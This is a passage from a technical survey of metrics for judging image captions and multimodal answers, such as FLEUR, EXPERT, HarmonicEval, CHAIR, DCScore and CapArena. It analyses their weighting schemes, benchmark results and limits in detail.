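Explaining before scoring doesn't help every model. When Lee and colleagues had LLaVA do this, FLEUR's tau on Flickr8k-Expert fell slightly, from 53.0 to 50.3. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, so its reasons may have been better.

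G-VEval did best on Flickr8k-Expert when given only the image, with a tau-c of 59.7, compared with 58.7 when it was also given references. The references sometimes made its scores less accurate. For the caption "A man scales a rock in the forest", all five references mention the climbing but none mentions the forest.

### EXPERT: explanations by criterion

Kim and colleagues trained a VLM for the task instead of relying on a prompt. Their metric, EXPERT, starts from the same LLaVA model as FLEUR. They trained it on captions with human scores from two existing datasets, Polaris and Nebula, and on about 42,000 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for these captions, each with parts on fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. They did not show GPT-4o the human scores, because when they did, it tended to criticize low-scoring captions on all three criteria, even those that were good on some of them.

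EXPERT learns to write the score first and then the three-part explanation. The researchers rounded the human scores to the nearest 0.1 for training, because a model writes a number digit by digit and gains little from learning to distinguish 0.59375 from 0.60. At test time, they apply FLEUR's smoothing.

The training raised tau on Flickr8k-Expert from FLEUR's 53.0 to 56.7. EXPERT still gives only one score, so a reader can learn from the explanation that a caption is ungrammatical but not how many points it lost for that. HarmonicEval rates each criterion separately.

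Kim and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o for a score without any training. Before smoothing, it beat FLEUR and EXPERT on every dataset, but smoothing helped it less, and afterwards EXPERT matched or beat it on every dataset except Composite. They suggest this may be because GPT-4o often treats a number such as "15" as a single token, which mixes up the probabilities for separate digits, and because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. The GPT-4o tests cost $106. A newer proprietary model might do better, since LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and this version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

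### The return to small models

VLM scorers are slow for developers who want to score thousands of captions after every model change. In *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) timed several metrics on the test sets of three captioning benchmarks. G-VEval took 11 hours, FLEUR 3.7 hours and CLIPScore less than 36 seconds. Their own metric, Pearl, took about two and a half minutes, 86 times as fast as FLEUR. They also wanted to avoid large language models because such models may favour their own output.

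Pearl gets embeddings of the image and caption from the existing models CLIP, BLIP-2 and BEiT-3. It passes them through a small network that learns from human ratings which similarities matter, instead of computing a cosine similarity. The researchers collected 333,397 ratings for this purpose from 2,360 people, covering captions for 75,535 images. The network can also use reference captions when they are available.

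Pearl was about as good as FLEUR at spotting a wrong noun in FOIL (96.7% against 96.8%), better on Flickr8k-Expert and clearly worse on Composite. It made one error that resembles CLIPScore's: it gave the caption "the elephant is brown" 0.21 for a photograph that showed something else, while people gave it 0. Hirano and colleagues suspect that the correct colour raised the score even though the subject was wrong.

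BEiTScore, the metric from Gomes and colleagues, processes the pieces of the image and the words of the caption together in one network, so each word can influence how the network uses each part of the image. CLIP, by contrast, compresses the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. BEiTScore's network is a version of BEiT-3 that had already been trained to answer questions about photographs.

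In training, the model first learns to tell correct captions from faulty ones, then learns to predict human ratings. A language model made most of the faulty captions by changing objects, actions, counts or spatial relations, and a program made others by shuffling or repeating words.

The larger version has 675 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of FLEUR or EXPERT, and needs about 31 times fewer arithmetic operations per caption. A smaller version has 222 million parameters. The larger one solved 34.5% of the Winoground examples, more than FLEUR (28.8%) and EXPERT (28.3%) but less than VQAScore (44.8%), which has 11.5 billion parameters. VQAScore's score is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes.

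### Results on the usual sets

The table puts the methods side by side. CIDEr and SPICE use four or five references, while the other rows use none.

| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert (tau-c) | Flickr8k-CF (tau-b) | Composite (tau-c) | Pascal-50S (%) | FOIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
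| PAC-S | 54.3 | 36.0 | 55.7 | 82.4 | 89.9 |
| FLEUR | 53.0 | 38.6 | 63.5 | 83.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted for a score | 54.3 | 39.3 | 65.9 | 82.9 | – |
| G-VEval | 59.7 | 38.7 | – | – | – |
| EXPERT | 56.7 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 84.7 | – |
| Pearl | 56.6 | 37.8 | 58.4 | – | 96.7 |
| BEiTScore, larger version | 60.2 | 39.6 | 59.5 | – | – |

BEiTScore leads on both Flickr8k sets, while the VLM scorers lead on Composite. Differences of two or three points between papers mean little. When Gomes and colleagues ran FLEUR and EXPERT on Composite, they got 60.8 and 61.8, not the 63.5 and 65.0 originally reported, which nearly closes the gap to BEiTScore. The reference-based rows also depend on the setup. Lee and colleagues list SPICE at 69.6% on Pascal-50S, nine points below the figure from Hessel and colleagues.

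An average can also hide which cases are hard. Some Pascal-50S pairs contain two human captions, only one of which belongs to the image, and CIDEr and CLIPScore each choose correctly in over 98% of these. When both human captions are correct, CLIPScore agrees with the majority of judges on only 56.5% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for CIDEr. CIDEr probably benefits because the judges saw only a reference caption, not the image.

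All these sets consist mostly of short captions. In the three sets with ratings, each caption has one overall score, so a high correlation does not show whether a metric detected bad grammar, a missing detail or padding. Some captions are also easy to reject. One example from Lee and colleagues' tests pairs a photograph of people looking at a mountain with a caption about a man asleep on the subway. Current VLMs rarely make mistakes that large, so a metric needs to detect smaller ones.

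BEiTScore's first training stage made little difference on the usual test sets but a large one on long captions with planted errors. Removing the stage left the larger version's tau on Composite unchanged at 59.5 and lowered it by only 2.4 points on Flickr8k-Expert, but it cut accuracy on the long captions from 90.5% to 76.1%. A developer who looked only at the usual sets might have dropped the stage. Other researchers have built metrics specifically for long captions, including VELA and Rigel.

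## Can one method score captions, answers and document answers criterion by criterion?

A VLM can score all three kinds of output if it gets a separate prompt for each criterion, and its ratings then agree moderately well with human ones. Combining the ratings into one overall score is harder. Oi and colleagues designed HarmonicEval to do both. It needs no reference texts and applies the same five criteria (correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness) to captions, answers about photographs, answers about documents, and referring expressions, which are phrases that pick out one object in a picture, such as "the cup on the left". Oi and colleagues presented the final version at LREC in May 2026, but the models in their experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

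### Five prompts for each text

The judge model is GPT-4o, in the version from August 2024. HarmonicEval scores a text in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives five separate prompts, one per criterion. Each prompt names the criterion and describes what every rating from 1 to 5 means. The wording changes slightly with the task, for example from "caption" to "answer".
2. The prompts for correctness and completeness include the image. The prompts for clarity, fluency and conciseness include only the text.
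3. For each criterion, a program reads the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the ratings 1 to 5. It computes their weighted average, as FLEUR does, and their standard deviation, which is small when GPT-4o strongly favours one rating and large when it hesitates between several.
4. The overall score is a weighted average of the five criterion scores. A criterion with a smaller standard deviation gets more weight.

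Only two of the five calls include the image, which saves money. However, GPT-4o rates conciseness without seeing the question, so it can detect repetition but cannot judge whether a detail helps answer the question. The top rating is for a text that conveys "all necessary information" in as few words as possible, which nobody can check from the text alone.

The correctness prompt overlaps with completeness. Its top rating is for a caption that "perfectly captures all relevant and discernible details", and the description of its lowest rating includes missing key elements. "A girl is outside" could therefore lose points for correctness even if it is entirely true, and again for completeness. THumB avoids this by counting each error only once.

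### Turning five scores into one

Oi and colleagues call their weighting scheme harmonic weighting. If σ is the standard deviation for a criterion, its weight is:

weight = σ^(−2(1 − γ)/γ) / *H*

*H* is the sum of the numerator over all five criteria, so the weights add up to 1. The setting γ (gamma), which is above 0 and at most 1, controls how strongly the standard deviations affect the weights. The default of 0.75 makes the exponent −2/3.

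In an invented example with only two criteria, GPT-4o rates a caption's correctness as 2 or 3 with 50% probability each. It rates the caption's fluency as 5 with 90% probability and 4 with 10%.

- Correctness has an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its unscaled weight is 0.5^(−2/3) = 1.59.
- Fluency has an average of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its unscaled weight is 0.3^(−2/3) = 2.23.
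- The sum is 3.82, so correctness gets 42% of the weight and fluency 58%.
- The overall score is 0.42 × 2.5 + 0.58 × 4.9, or about 3.90.

A plain average would give 3.70. Other values of γ change the result as follows:

| γ | Exponent | Weight of correctness | Weight of fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.70 |
| 0.75 | −0.67 | 42% | 58% | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 26% | 74% | 4.26 |
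| 0.01 | −198 | 0% | 100% | 4.90 |

With γ = 1, the standard deviations have no effect and the method takes a plain average. With γ = 0.5, each weight is proportional to 1/σ², which is inverse variance weighting. As γ approaches 0, the score depends only on the criterion GPT-4o is most confident about.

Inverse variance weighting, which gives the most precise measurement the most weight, is the best way to combine several noisy measurements of the same thing, such as three scales' readings of one parcel's weight. But correctness and fluency are different quantities. Oi and colleagues partly accept this. They note that each criterion has some variance of its own beyond random noise, so they chose a value halfway between the plain average and inverse variance weighting.

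### Confidence is not importance

In the example, the caption is probably wrong about the image, yet GPT-4o's confidence in the fluency rating and its uncertainty about correctness together raise the overall score from 3.70 to 3.90. Suppose a second caption has the same fluency rating, but GPT-4o is fairly sure about its correctness, giving 90% probability to 3 and 10% to 2. Its correctness score averages 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so both criteria get equal weight and the overall score is again 3.90. The second caption ties with the first despite its higher correctness score (2.9 against 2.5).

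The problem can grow when all five criteria count. Clarity, fluency and conciseness already make up 60% of a plain average. If each of these three has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the invented example, and correctness and completeness each have one of 0.5, their share rises to 68%.

Oi and colleagues argue that the weights adapt to the task. If a criterion matters little for a certain kind of text, they expect GPT-4o to be less confident in rating it, which lowers the criterion's weight. That may happen sometimes, but a judge can also be very confident about something unimportant. For example, most people can tell that "A cat sits on a mat" is good English, whether or not the picture shows a cat.

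The HarmonicEval paper's test of γ suggests that confidence is a poor guide to weighting the criteria. At γ = 0.01, where the most confident criterion almost alone determines the result, HarmonicEval agreed with people's overall choices only 57.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. Agreement was 73.2% at γ = 0.5, 73.4% at 0.75 and 72.6% at 1.

*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes a text-scoring system that gives more weight to criteria whose scores separate texts from one another, which is almost the opposite of harmonic weighting. If nearly every text got a 5 for fluency, this system would give fluency little weight, while harmonic weighting can give it a large weight because GPT-4o assigns the 5 with high confidence. The paper also warns that scores from language models tend to bunch together, especially with small, cheap models, and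 that averaging repeated runs cannot restore differences missing from the scores.

The formula also fails when GPT-4o puts all its probability on one rating, because the standard deviation is then zero and zero can't be raised to a negative power. A standard deviation close to zero can give one criterion most of the weight. If GPT-4o puts 99.99% on 5 for fluency and the rest on 4, the standard deviation is 0.01. With correctness as before, fluency gets 93% of the weight and the overall score is 4.83. A minimum standard deviation would prevent both problems, so implementations based on the formulas should include one.

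### The MMHE benchmark

To test HarmonicEval, Oi and colleagues built MMHE (Multi-task Multi-criteria Human Evaluation), which has ratings for each criterion in all four tasks. For each task, they took 100 images from existing datasets and collected three machine-written texts per image.

| Task | Source of the images | Instruction to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Referring expressions | RefCOCO | Write a caption for the area inside a red box |
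| Answers about photographs | OK-VQA | Answer and explain in two or three sentences |
| Answers about documents | VisualMRC | Answer and explain in two or three sentences |
| Captions | COCO | Write a one-sentence caption |

Ten VLMs, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and three Qwen models, wrote the texts. The instruction for referring expressions omitted the task's requirement that the phrase distinguish the object from others nearby, so some models may have written descriptions that did not make clear which object was meant.

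Five expert proofreaders, all native speakers of English, rated the texts from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Three of them rated each text independently, which gives 4 × 300 × 5 × 3 = 18,000 ratings. Their instructions were almost the same as GPT-4o's prompts. This makes the comparison fair but probably also raises the agreement, because people with a different idea of correctness might have rated the texts differently.

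For overall quality, the raters instead saw three texts for the same image and picked the best. Oi and colleagues avoided a five-point scale here because it is hard to define what each point would mean, and the definitions could bias the result.

Ratings for correctness and completeness were spread across the scale in most tasks, so the models made many mistakes and left things out. Fluency ratings were mostly 5. For clarity and conciseness, 5 was the most common rating, but many ratings were lower.

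### Results for overall quality

A best-of-three choice can be split into pairs of one preferred and one rejected text. The table gives each metric's accuracy on these pairs, in percent. GPT-FLEUR is FLEUR's single-rating method with GPT-4o in place of LLaVA-1.5.

| Metric | Captions | Answers about photographs | Answers about documents | Referring expressions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
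| CIDEr | 42.7 | 25.0 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 43.1 |
| METEOR | 53.6 | 29.4 | 59.7 | 44.4 | 46.8 |
| BERTScore | 53.1 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| CLIPScore | 52.0 | 39.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| FLEUR | 73.9 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-FLEUR | 76.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 60.1 | 71.9 |
| HarmonicEval | 77.0 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 66.6 | 73.4 |

HarmonicEval had the best average, but GPT-FLEUR beat it on documents. Metrics based on a VLM's ratings did much better than the rest. CLIPScore, at 53.2%, did only slightly better than guessing.

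On answers about photographs, CIDEr gave the worse answer the higher score three times out of four, probably because of length. OK-VQA's reference answers are usually a word or two, but the models were also instructed to explain their answers. If the reference is "elephant", CIDEr gives its highest score to that word alone, while people preferred an answer that also gave the reason.

The correlations with the human ratings fit this explanation. On answers about photographs, CIDEr's correlation (Kendall's tau times 100) was −39.0 with completeness, −27.8 with correctness and −26.0 with fluency, but only −3.8 with conciseness, so answers with higher CIDEr scores tended to get worse ratings. On document answers, all its correlations were positive, between 15.8 and 23.8. VisualMRC's reference answers are longer, so a full answer shares more words with them.

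### How many pairs decide the ranking

The lead of 73.4 over 71.9 may come from very few pairs. The paper's percentages for answers about photographs all match whole numbers of pairs out of 68, if the last digit was cut off and not rounded. For example, 52/68 is 76.47% and 51/68 is exactly 75%. HarmonicEval's lead over GPT-FLEUR on that task would then be a single pair.

The same arithmetic gives 108 pairs for referring expressions and 192 for captions. For documents, the results of the GPT-4o methods fit 166 pairs, while those of the older metrics fit 164. These counts are inferred from the percentages, and Oi and colleagues did not publish them. They could be slightly off, because one caption result for a smaller judge model doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 192.

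All these numbers are even, which would make sense if each best-of-three choice produced two pairs by pairing the winner with each of the other two texts. The 68 pairs would then come from only 34 of the 100 photographs. The other 66 photographs may have dropped out because the raters disagreed about the best answer, but that is a guess.

The table converts the percentages to numbers of correct pairs and adds three simplified versions of HarmonicEval. Two come from the same paper, and the third, which has no smoothing, comes from an earlier Japanese paper on the method, *複数タスク・複数項目に跨ったマルチモーダル自動評価手法* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025). Ohi and Oi are two spellings of the same name.

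| Version | Referring expressions (108) | Photographs (68) | Documents (166) | Captions (192) | Total (534) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmonicEval | 72 | 52 | 122 | 148 | 394 |
| Plain average of the five scores | 71 | 51 | 122 | 147 | 391 |
| One prompt that asks for an overall score on the five criteria | 67 | 50 | 126 | 147 | 390 |
| GPT-FLEUR | 65 | 51 | 127 | 146 | 389 |
| HarmonicEval without smoothing | 73 | 48 | 117 | 139 | 377 |

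On these counts, HarmonicEval got five more of the 534 pairs right than GPT-FLEUR, with ten more across three tasks and five fewer on documents. Two equally good metrics that disagreed on 15 pairs would split them 10 to 5, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time. HarmonicEval and GPT-FLEUR may have disagreed on more than 15 pairs, which would make a lead of five even more likely to arise by chance.

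Harmonic weighting seems to account for three pairs, one in each task except documents. The choice of γ = 0.75 over 0.5 depends on one caption pair. Smoothing, which was already part of FLEUR, is the part of the method that clearly helped. Without it, the average accuracy was 70.2%, and HarmonicEval would get 17 fewer pairs right, probably because of ties.

The comparison could also be slightly unfair to GPT-FLEUR, because FLEUR's digit-by-digit smoothing is hard to adapt to GPT-4o, as Oi and colleagues mention in their appendix.

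On documents, both methods that asked for one overall score did better than the five separate ratings. The overall quality of a document answer may depend mostly on whether it is right, and a method that gives three fifths or more of the weight to language would count correctness too little. Someone who needs one number for document answers could ask for a single rating or give correctness most of the weight.

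### Do the separate scores measure their own criteria?

The evidence for HarmonicEval is stronger for its separate criterion scores than for its overall score. Oi and colleagues correlated each criterion score with the human ratings for that criterion. GPT-FLEUR gives only one score per text, so they correlated that score with the human ratings for every criterion.

| Task | Method | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency | Conciseness |
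|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring expressions | HarmonicEval | 23.2 | 30.8 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 |
| | GPT-FLEUR | 19.7 | 30.6 | 14.0 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Photographs | HarmonicEval | 53.5 | 50.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 44.4 |
| | GPT-FLEUR | 54.7 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| Documents | HarmonicEval | 60.0 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | 45.8 |
| | GPT-FLEUR | 59.0 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Captions | HarmonicEval | 44.7 | 50.3 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 22.8 |
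| | GPT-FLEUR | 47.5 | 47.7 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

For correctness, GPT-FLEUR's single score was about as good as a separate prompt, and slightly better on photographs and captions. Separate prompts helped most with conciseness, where the correlation was 1.5 to 2.2 times as high, and with fluency in every task except referring expressions. A single rating of how well a text describes an image mostly measures whether the text is true, and leaves out much of what people notice about the writing.

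HarmonicEval's main weakness is clarity. On captions, its clarity score had a correlation of 19.8, lower than GPT-FLEUR's 25.3 and the original FLEUR's 25.9. On answers about photographs, FLEUR reached 39.9 against HarmonicEval's 31.8, even though FLEUR's prompt asks for one general rating. HarmonicEval's clarity prompt may partly explain this, because it gives "or" as an example of ambiguous language, but "a coat or a blanket" can be the clearest honest description of a blurred object. GPT-4o also rates clarity without the image, so it cannot check whether "the man on the left" could refer to two people.

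A correlation of 50 on one criterion also doesn't prove that GPT-4o rated only that criterion. Good texts tend to be good in several ways, so a score for general quality correlates with all five criteria. A stricter test would also correlate each of GPT-4o's scores with the human ratings for the other four criteria. GPT-3.5 failed that kind of test in Hu and colleagues' study of summaries.

### Weaker judges and short captions

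Oi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two smaller judges. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, HarmonicEval averaged 69.7% and FLEUR 68.5%. With the 7-billion version, FLEUR led 68.6% to 67.4%, because the small model rated texts as less concise than people did. HarmonicEval's five prompts give a weak judge more chances to make a systematic mistake.

A stronger judge did not help in every task. FLEUR with the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy on referring expressions, 69.4%, and HarmonicEval with the 13-billion-parameter model had the highest on answers about photographs, 77.9%. GPT-4o helped mainly on documents, where FLEUR's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 76.5%, probably because GPT-4o was better at reading the text on the page.

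HarmonicEval did about as well as other VLM-based metrics on the usual caption test sets. It reached a tau of 53.1 on Flickr8k-Expert (well below G-VEval's 59.7), 39.2 on Flickr8k-CF and 66.2 on Composite (above EXPERT's 65.0), and an accuracy of 82.4% on Pascal-50S and 97.8% on FOIL. For the first four sets, Oi and colleagues used only the correctness and completeness prompts, because the captions are short and fewer prompts cost less, so those results don't test the other three criteria.

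### What a reader learns from five numbers

Ohi and colleagues show why separate scores are useful with a question about what a person in a picture is doing. The model answers that a man is sitting on an elephant, then describes his black clothes, his light-coloured hat and the position of his elbows. A method that gives one score and an explanation awards the answer full marks, with praise for its detail. When rated by criterion, the answer gets 5 for correctness, completeness and fluency, 4 for clarity and 2 for conciseness. A developer can see from the conciseness score that the model should write less.

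In the paper's other illustration, a referring expression gets 4 out of 5 overall. It scores 5 each for correctness, completeness and conciseness, but 2 for clarity and 3 for fluency. A developer could not tell from the overall score alone what to fix.

HarmonicEval can also explain its scores in words when asked. Oi and colleagues published two comparisons with FLEUR on captions. In one, HarmonicEval lowered its score for badly written English that FLEUR overlooked, and in the other it identified wrong details more precisely. These two selected examples show the kind of explanation the method produces, but not how often its explanations are right.

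### Limits and later work

Oi and colleagues state several limits. A γ of 0.75 is not guaranteed to be best for every task and judge. Token probabilities only approximate the judge's uncertainty and may be biased. The five criteria are general, and a specialised field may need its own. Oi and colleagues left out coherence, for example, because it matters more in long texts such as summaries. MMHE covers only English and 100 images per task.

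All ten VLMs that wrote the texts are now at least two years old, and several had trouble reading documents. Better models would make fewer obvious mistakes, so the pairs would be harder to judge. GPT-4o also wrote some of the texts it later scored, so its scores could favour texts in its own style.

Other researchers have cited HarmonicEval, but citing it does not replicate its results. *VELA* (2025), which presents a metric for long captions, lists it among its references. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring captions from several perspectives, but the paper's results tables, which cover a dozen other reference-free metrics on still images, do not include HarmonicEval.

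Koyama and colleagues also criticise how such methods derive scores from token probabilities. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, but a rating needs only five. In four recent VLMs, many irrelevant tokens received raw scores about as high as those of the digits 1 to 5, which the researchers argue adds noise. This noise would affect HarmonicEval twice, because it uses the probabilities for both the ratings and the weights.

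Their remedy is a small network that outputs only the five ratings. They first train it to copy the original model's ratings, then train the rest of the model on human ratings. The gain on still images was modest. Tau was 59.9 on Flickr8k-Expert and 64.3 on Composite, compared with 59.4 and 63.0 for a version that kept the original output and had the same training on human ratings.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also uses the full set of probabilities, but to combine several text-judging models instead of several criteria. A small program learns how much weight to give each judge for each example. Across 16 test settings, the combined score's rank correlation with the correct scores was on average 0.039 higher than the best single judge's, and it was higher in 12 settings. The best way to combine the judges depended on the task and on which judges were available. If the same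 holds for criteria, developers would do better to set the weights for each task from a sample of human choices than to rely on one value of γ.

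## How are long, detailed captions judged?

MMHE captions are one sentence long, and COCO captions average about 10 words. On a 2025 leaderboard for detailed captions, one model's captions averaged 94 words and another's averaged 417. At those lengths, short-caption metrics have three problems.

- A paragraph can contain dozens of separate statements, and one overall score doesn't show which of them are wrong.
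- Every extra statement is another chance to invent something. If each statement has a 5% chance of being false, 14% of captions with three statements contain an error, but 79% of captions with 30 statements do.
- A long caption contains more true details that no reference mentions, and a metric that compares words will mark them down.

CLIPScore's 77-token limit also matters more for long captions. *MONET* (2026), which introduces a large image-text dataset, recommends versions of CLIP that accept 248 tokens, because their rankings of several captioning models matched human preferences.

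### Scoring statement by statement

The usual remedy is to score each statement separately. A language model splits the caption into claims that each state one fact, such as "the dog is brown", and a judge model checks each claim. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are correct, recall is the share of the reference's claims that the caption covers, and F1 combines the two as it does for document answers. In this invented example, two captions describe the same photograph:

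| Caption | Claims | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Long | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The long caption has the higher F1, although it makes nine false statements and the short one makes only one. Someone who uses captions to search a photo archive might prefer the long one, but a reader who can't see the picture can't tell which nine statements are false. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is a choice. F0.5 gives precision more weight, and on that measure the short caption scores 0.72 and the long one 0.70.

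The result also depends on how the claims are checked. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measures the caption precision of 14 models in two ways. Qwen3.5-4B came last (0.313) when a program looked for its words in the human references, and first (0.879) when Claude Haiku 4.5 split its captions into claims and compared their meaning with the same references. The judge excluded unverifiable claims, such as a remark about 1980s style, but marked a wooden beam as unsupported because no reference mentioned one. A true detail can therefore count as an error unless the judge also sees the image.

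### CHAIR: counting invented objects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, an early version of this idea that checks only objects. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one such object.

CHAIR covers 80 types of object that annotators outlined in COCO's photographs. A program finds mentions of these objects in the caption, using a list of synonyms that maps "player" to "person", for example. An object counts as present in the photograph if the annotators outlined it or a reference caption mentions it. Both sources are needed because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out many objects.

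One model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph had no bench. The caption mentions three objects, so its CHAIRi score, the fraction of mentioned objects that are not in the image, is 0.33. Its CIDEr score is 0.87, higher than the 0.54 for another model's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone."

Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained an invented object (a measure called CHAIRs). Training a model to maximize CIDEr often increased this share. For the TopDown model, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and CHAIRs from 8.4% to 13.6%.

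Researchers still use CHAIR to judge long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. At that length CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object, is hard to interpret, because a caption with one invented object among 20 counts the same as a caption with ten. CHAIR also ignores colours, positions and any object outside its 80 types, and a caption that mentions no objects is never penalised.

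### DCScore and DeCapBench

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, proposed DCScore, which checks every kind of claim and also measures recall:

1. Human experts split a detailed reference description into single claims. A language model does the same for the candidate, and marks which claims describe the image and which add something else, such as background knowledge.
2. A language model decides which of the candidate's claims the reference states or implies.
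3. GPT-4o looks at the image and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each of the candidate's claims is correct.

Precision is the share of correct claims. Recall gives credit for true details that the reference lacks:

recall = (matched claims + correct extra claims) / (reference claims + correct extra claims)

The final score averages two F1 scores, one for all claims and one for the descriptive claims only.

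Suppose the reference in the earlier example has 20 claims. The short caption matches eight and adds one correct claim that the reference lacks, so its recall is 9/21, or 0.43. The long caption matches 14 and adds seven correct claims, so its recall is 21/27, or 0.78. The F1 scores become 0.58 and 0.74.

The formula keeps true details from counting against a caption, but padding also raises the score. If the short caption added 20 true but trivial claims, such as that the grass is green, its precision would be 29/30 and its recall 29/41. Its F1 would rise to 0.82, above the long caption's 0.74, even though it covered no more of the reference.

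To test DCScore, Ye and colleagues collected human ratings of 500 captions. The paper has an "X" where the number of raters should be. DCScore's Kendall's tau with the ratings was 0.53, against 0.42 for FLEUR and 0.06 for CIDEr. Its tau fell to 0.44 with short COCO-style references instead of detailed ones. References written by GPT-4o gave nearly the same tau as human-written ones, 0.52.

DeCapBench applies DCScore to 400 images with detailed human-checked descriptions. Its ranking of 13 VLMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from human votes. The human ranking is itself uncertain because it rests on just over 1,000 comparisons, about 13 per pair of models.

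### What happened when the score guided training

Ye and colleagues also used claims to train models. They rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were correct, for the number of claims it made, or for both. The table gives the resulting DeCapBench scores for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5:

| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.50 | 25.55 |
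| Share of correct claims | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Number of claims | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

Rewarding only the number of claims cut the smaller model's scores by more than half, because nothing discouraged false claims. Rewarding only correctness barely helped, probably because a model can avoid errors by writing less.

The same training raised the score of a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 43.49 to 55.65, above GPT-4o's 53.44. This is weak evidence that the trained model describes images better than GPT-4o, because the reward and the benchmark measure almost the same things. On WildVision, which tests conversation about images, the trained model scored 59.60 and GPT-4o scored 89.41.

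*VCap* (2026) compares a claim-based training reward with human verdicts on 500 images. The reward and the human judges each ranked captions from five models, and they agreed on which of two captions was better 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges ranked the trained model first, and its captions were three to four times as long as those of the closed models. The judges confirmed which facts each caption had missed or got wrong, so they probably gave little weight to the extra reading.

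### CAPEval: checklists written by people

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checks captions against what a good caption should contain. Annotators wrote a long description of each of 300 images, and the researchers turned the descriptions into 14,965 yes/no questions, about 50 per image. One question about a photograph of an amusement park is whether the caption describes the roller coaster track as purple.

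A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the caption and marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned. Coverage is the share of items that the caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of mentioned items that are correct. A caption that calls the track green therefore gains coverage and loses precision. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all items that the caption gets right:

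| Model | Coverage | Precision | Items right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 82.5 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 58% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5 | 45.1 | 20% |

CAPEval's precision differs from DCScore's because CAPEval's judge isn't given the image and checks the caption only against the checklist. If a caption describes a flock of flamingos that isn't in the amusement park image, no checklist item covers them, so precision doesn't change.

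Liu and colleagues also trained other models on captions from ten of the captioning models. Coverage better predicted how well the trained VLMs understood images, while precision better predicted how well image generators followed prompts. If this holds up, the choice between the short and the long caption depends on the use even when the captions are only for training models. But ten captioning models is a small sample, and their coverage and precision have a correlation of about 0.81, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

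### CapArena: what people choose

In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two detailed captions was better. They first tried ratings from 1 to 5, but annotators disagreed too much because most captions covered the main content. The final dataset has 6,522 votes on captions written by 14 VLMs and by people. Annotators had instructions to penalize invented objects heavily and to mark down captions that were noticeably too long.

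The researchers then tested automatic metrics on the same pairs. Caption-level agreement is the share of pairs on which the metric's result matched the annotator's choice (one caption, the other or a tie). Model-level agreement is the Spearman correlation between the metric's ranking of the models and the annotators' ranking.

| Method | Caption level | Model level |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |
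| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| LongCLIPScore | 0.400 | −0.226 |
| FLEUR | 0.458 | 0.393 |
| CAPTURE (compares objects, attributes and relations) | 0.525 | 0.613 |
| VDC-Score (questions based on the reference) | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Always choose the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a reference | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| A second person | 0.683 | – |

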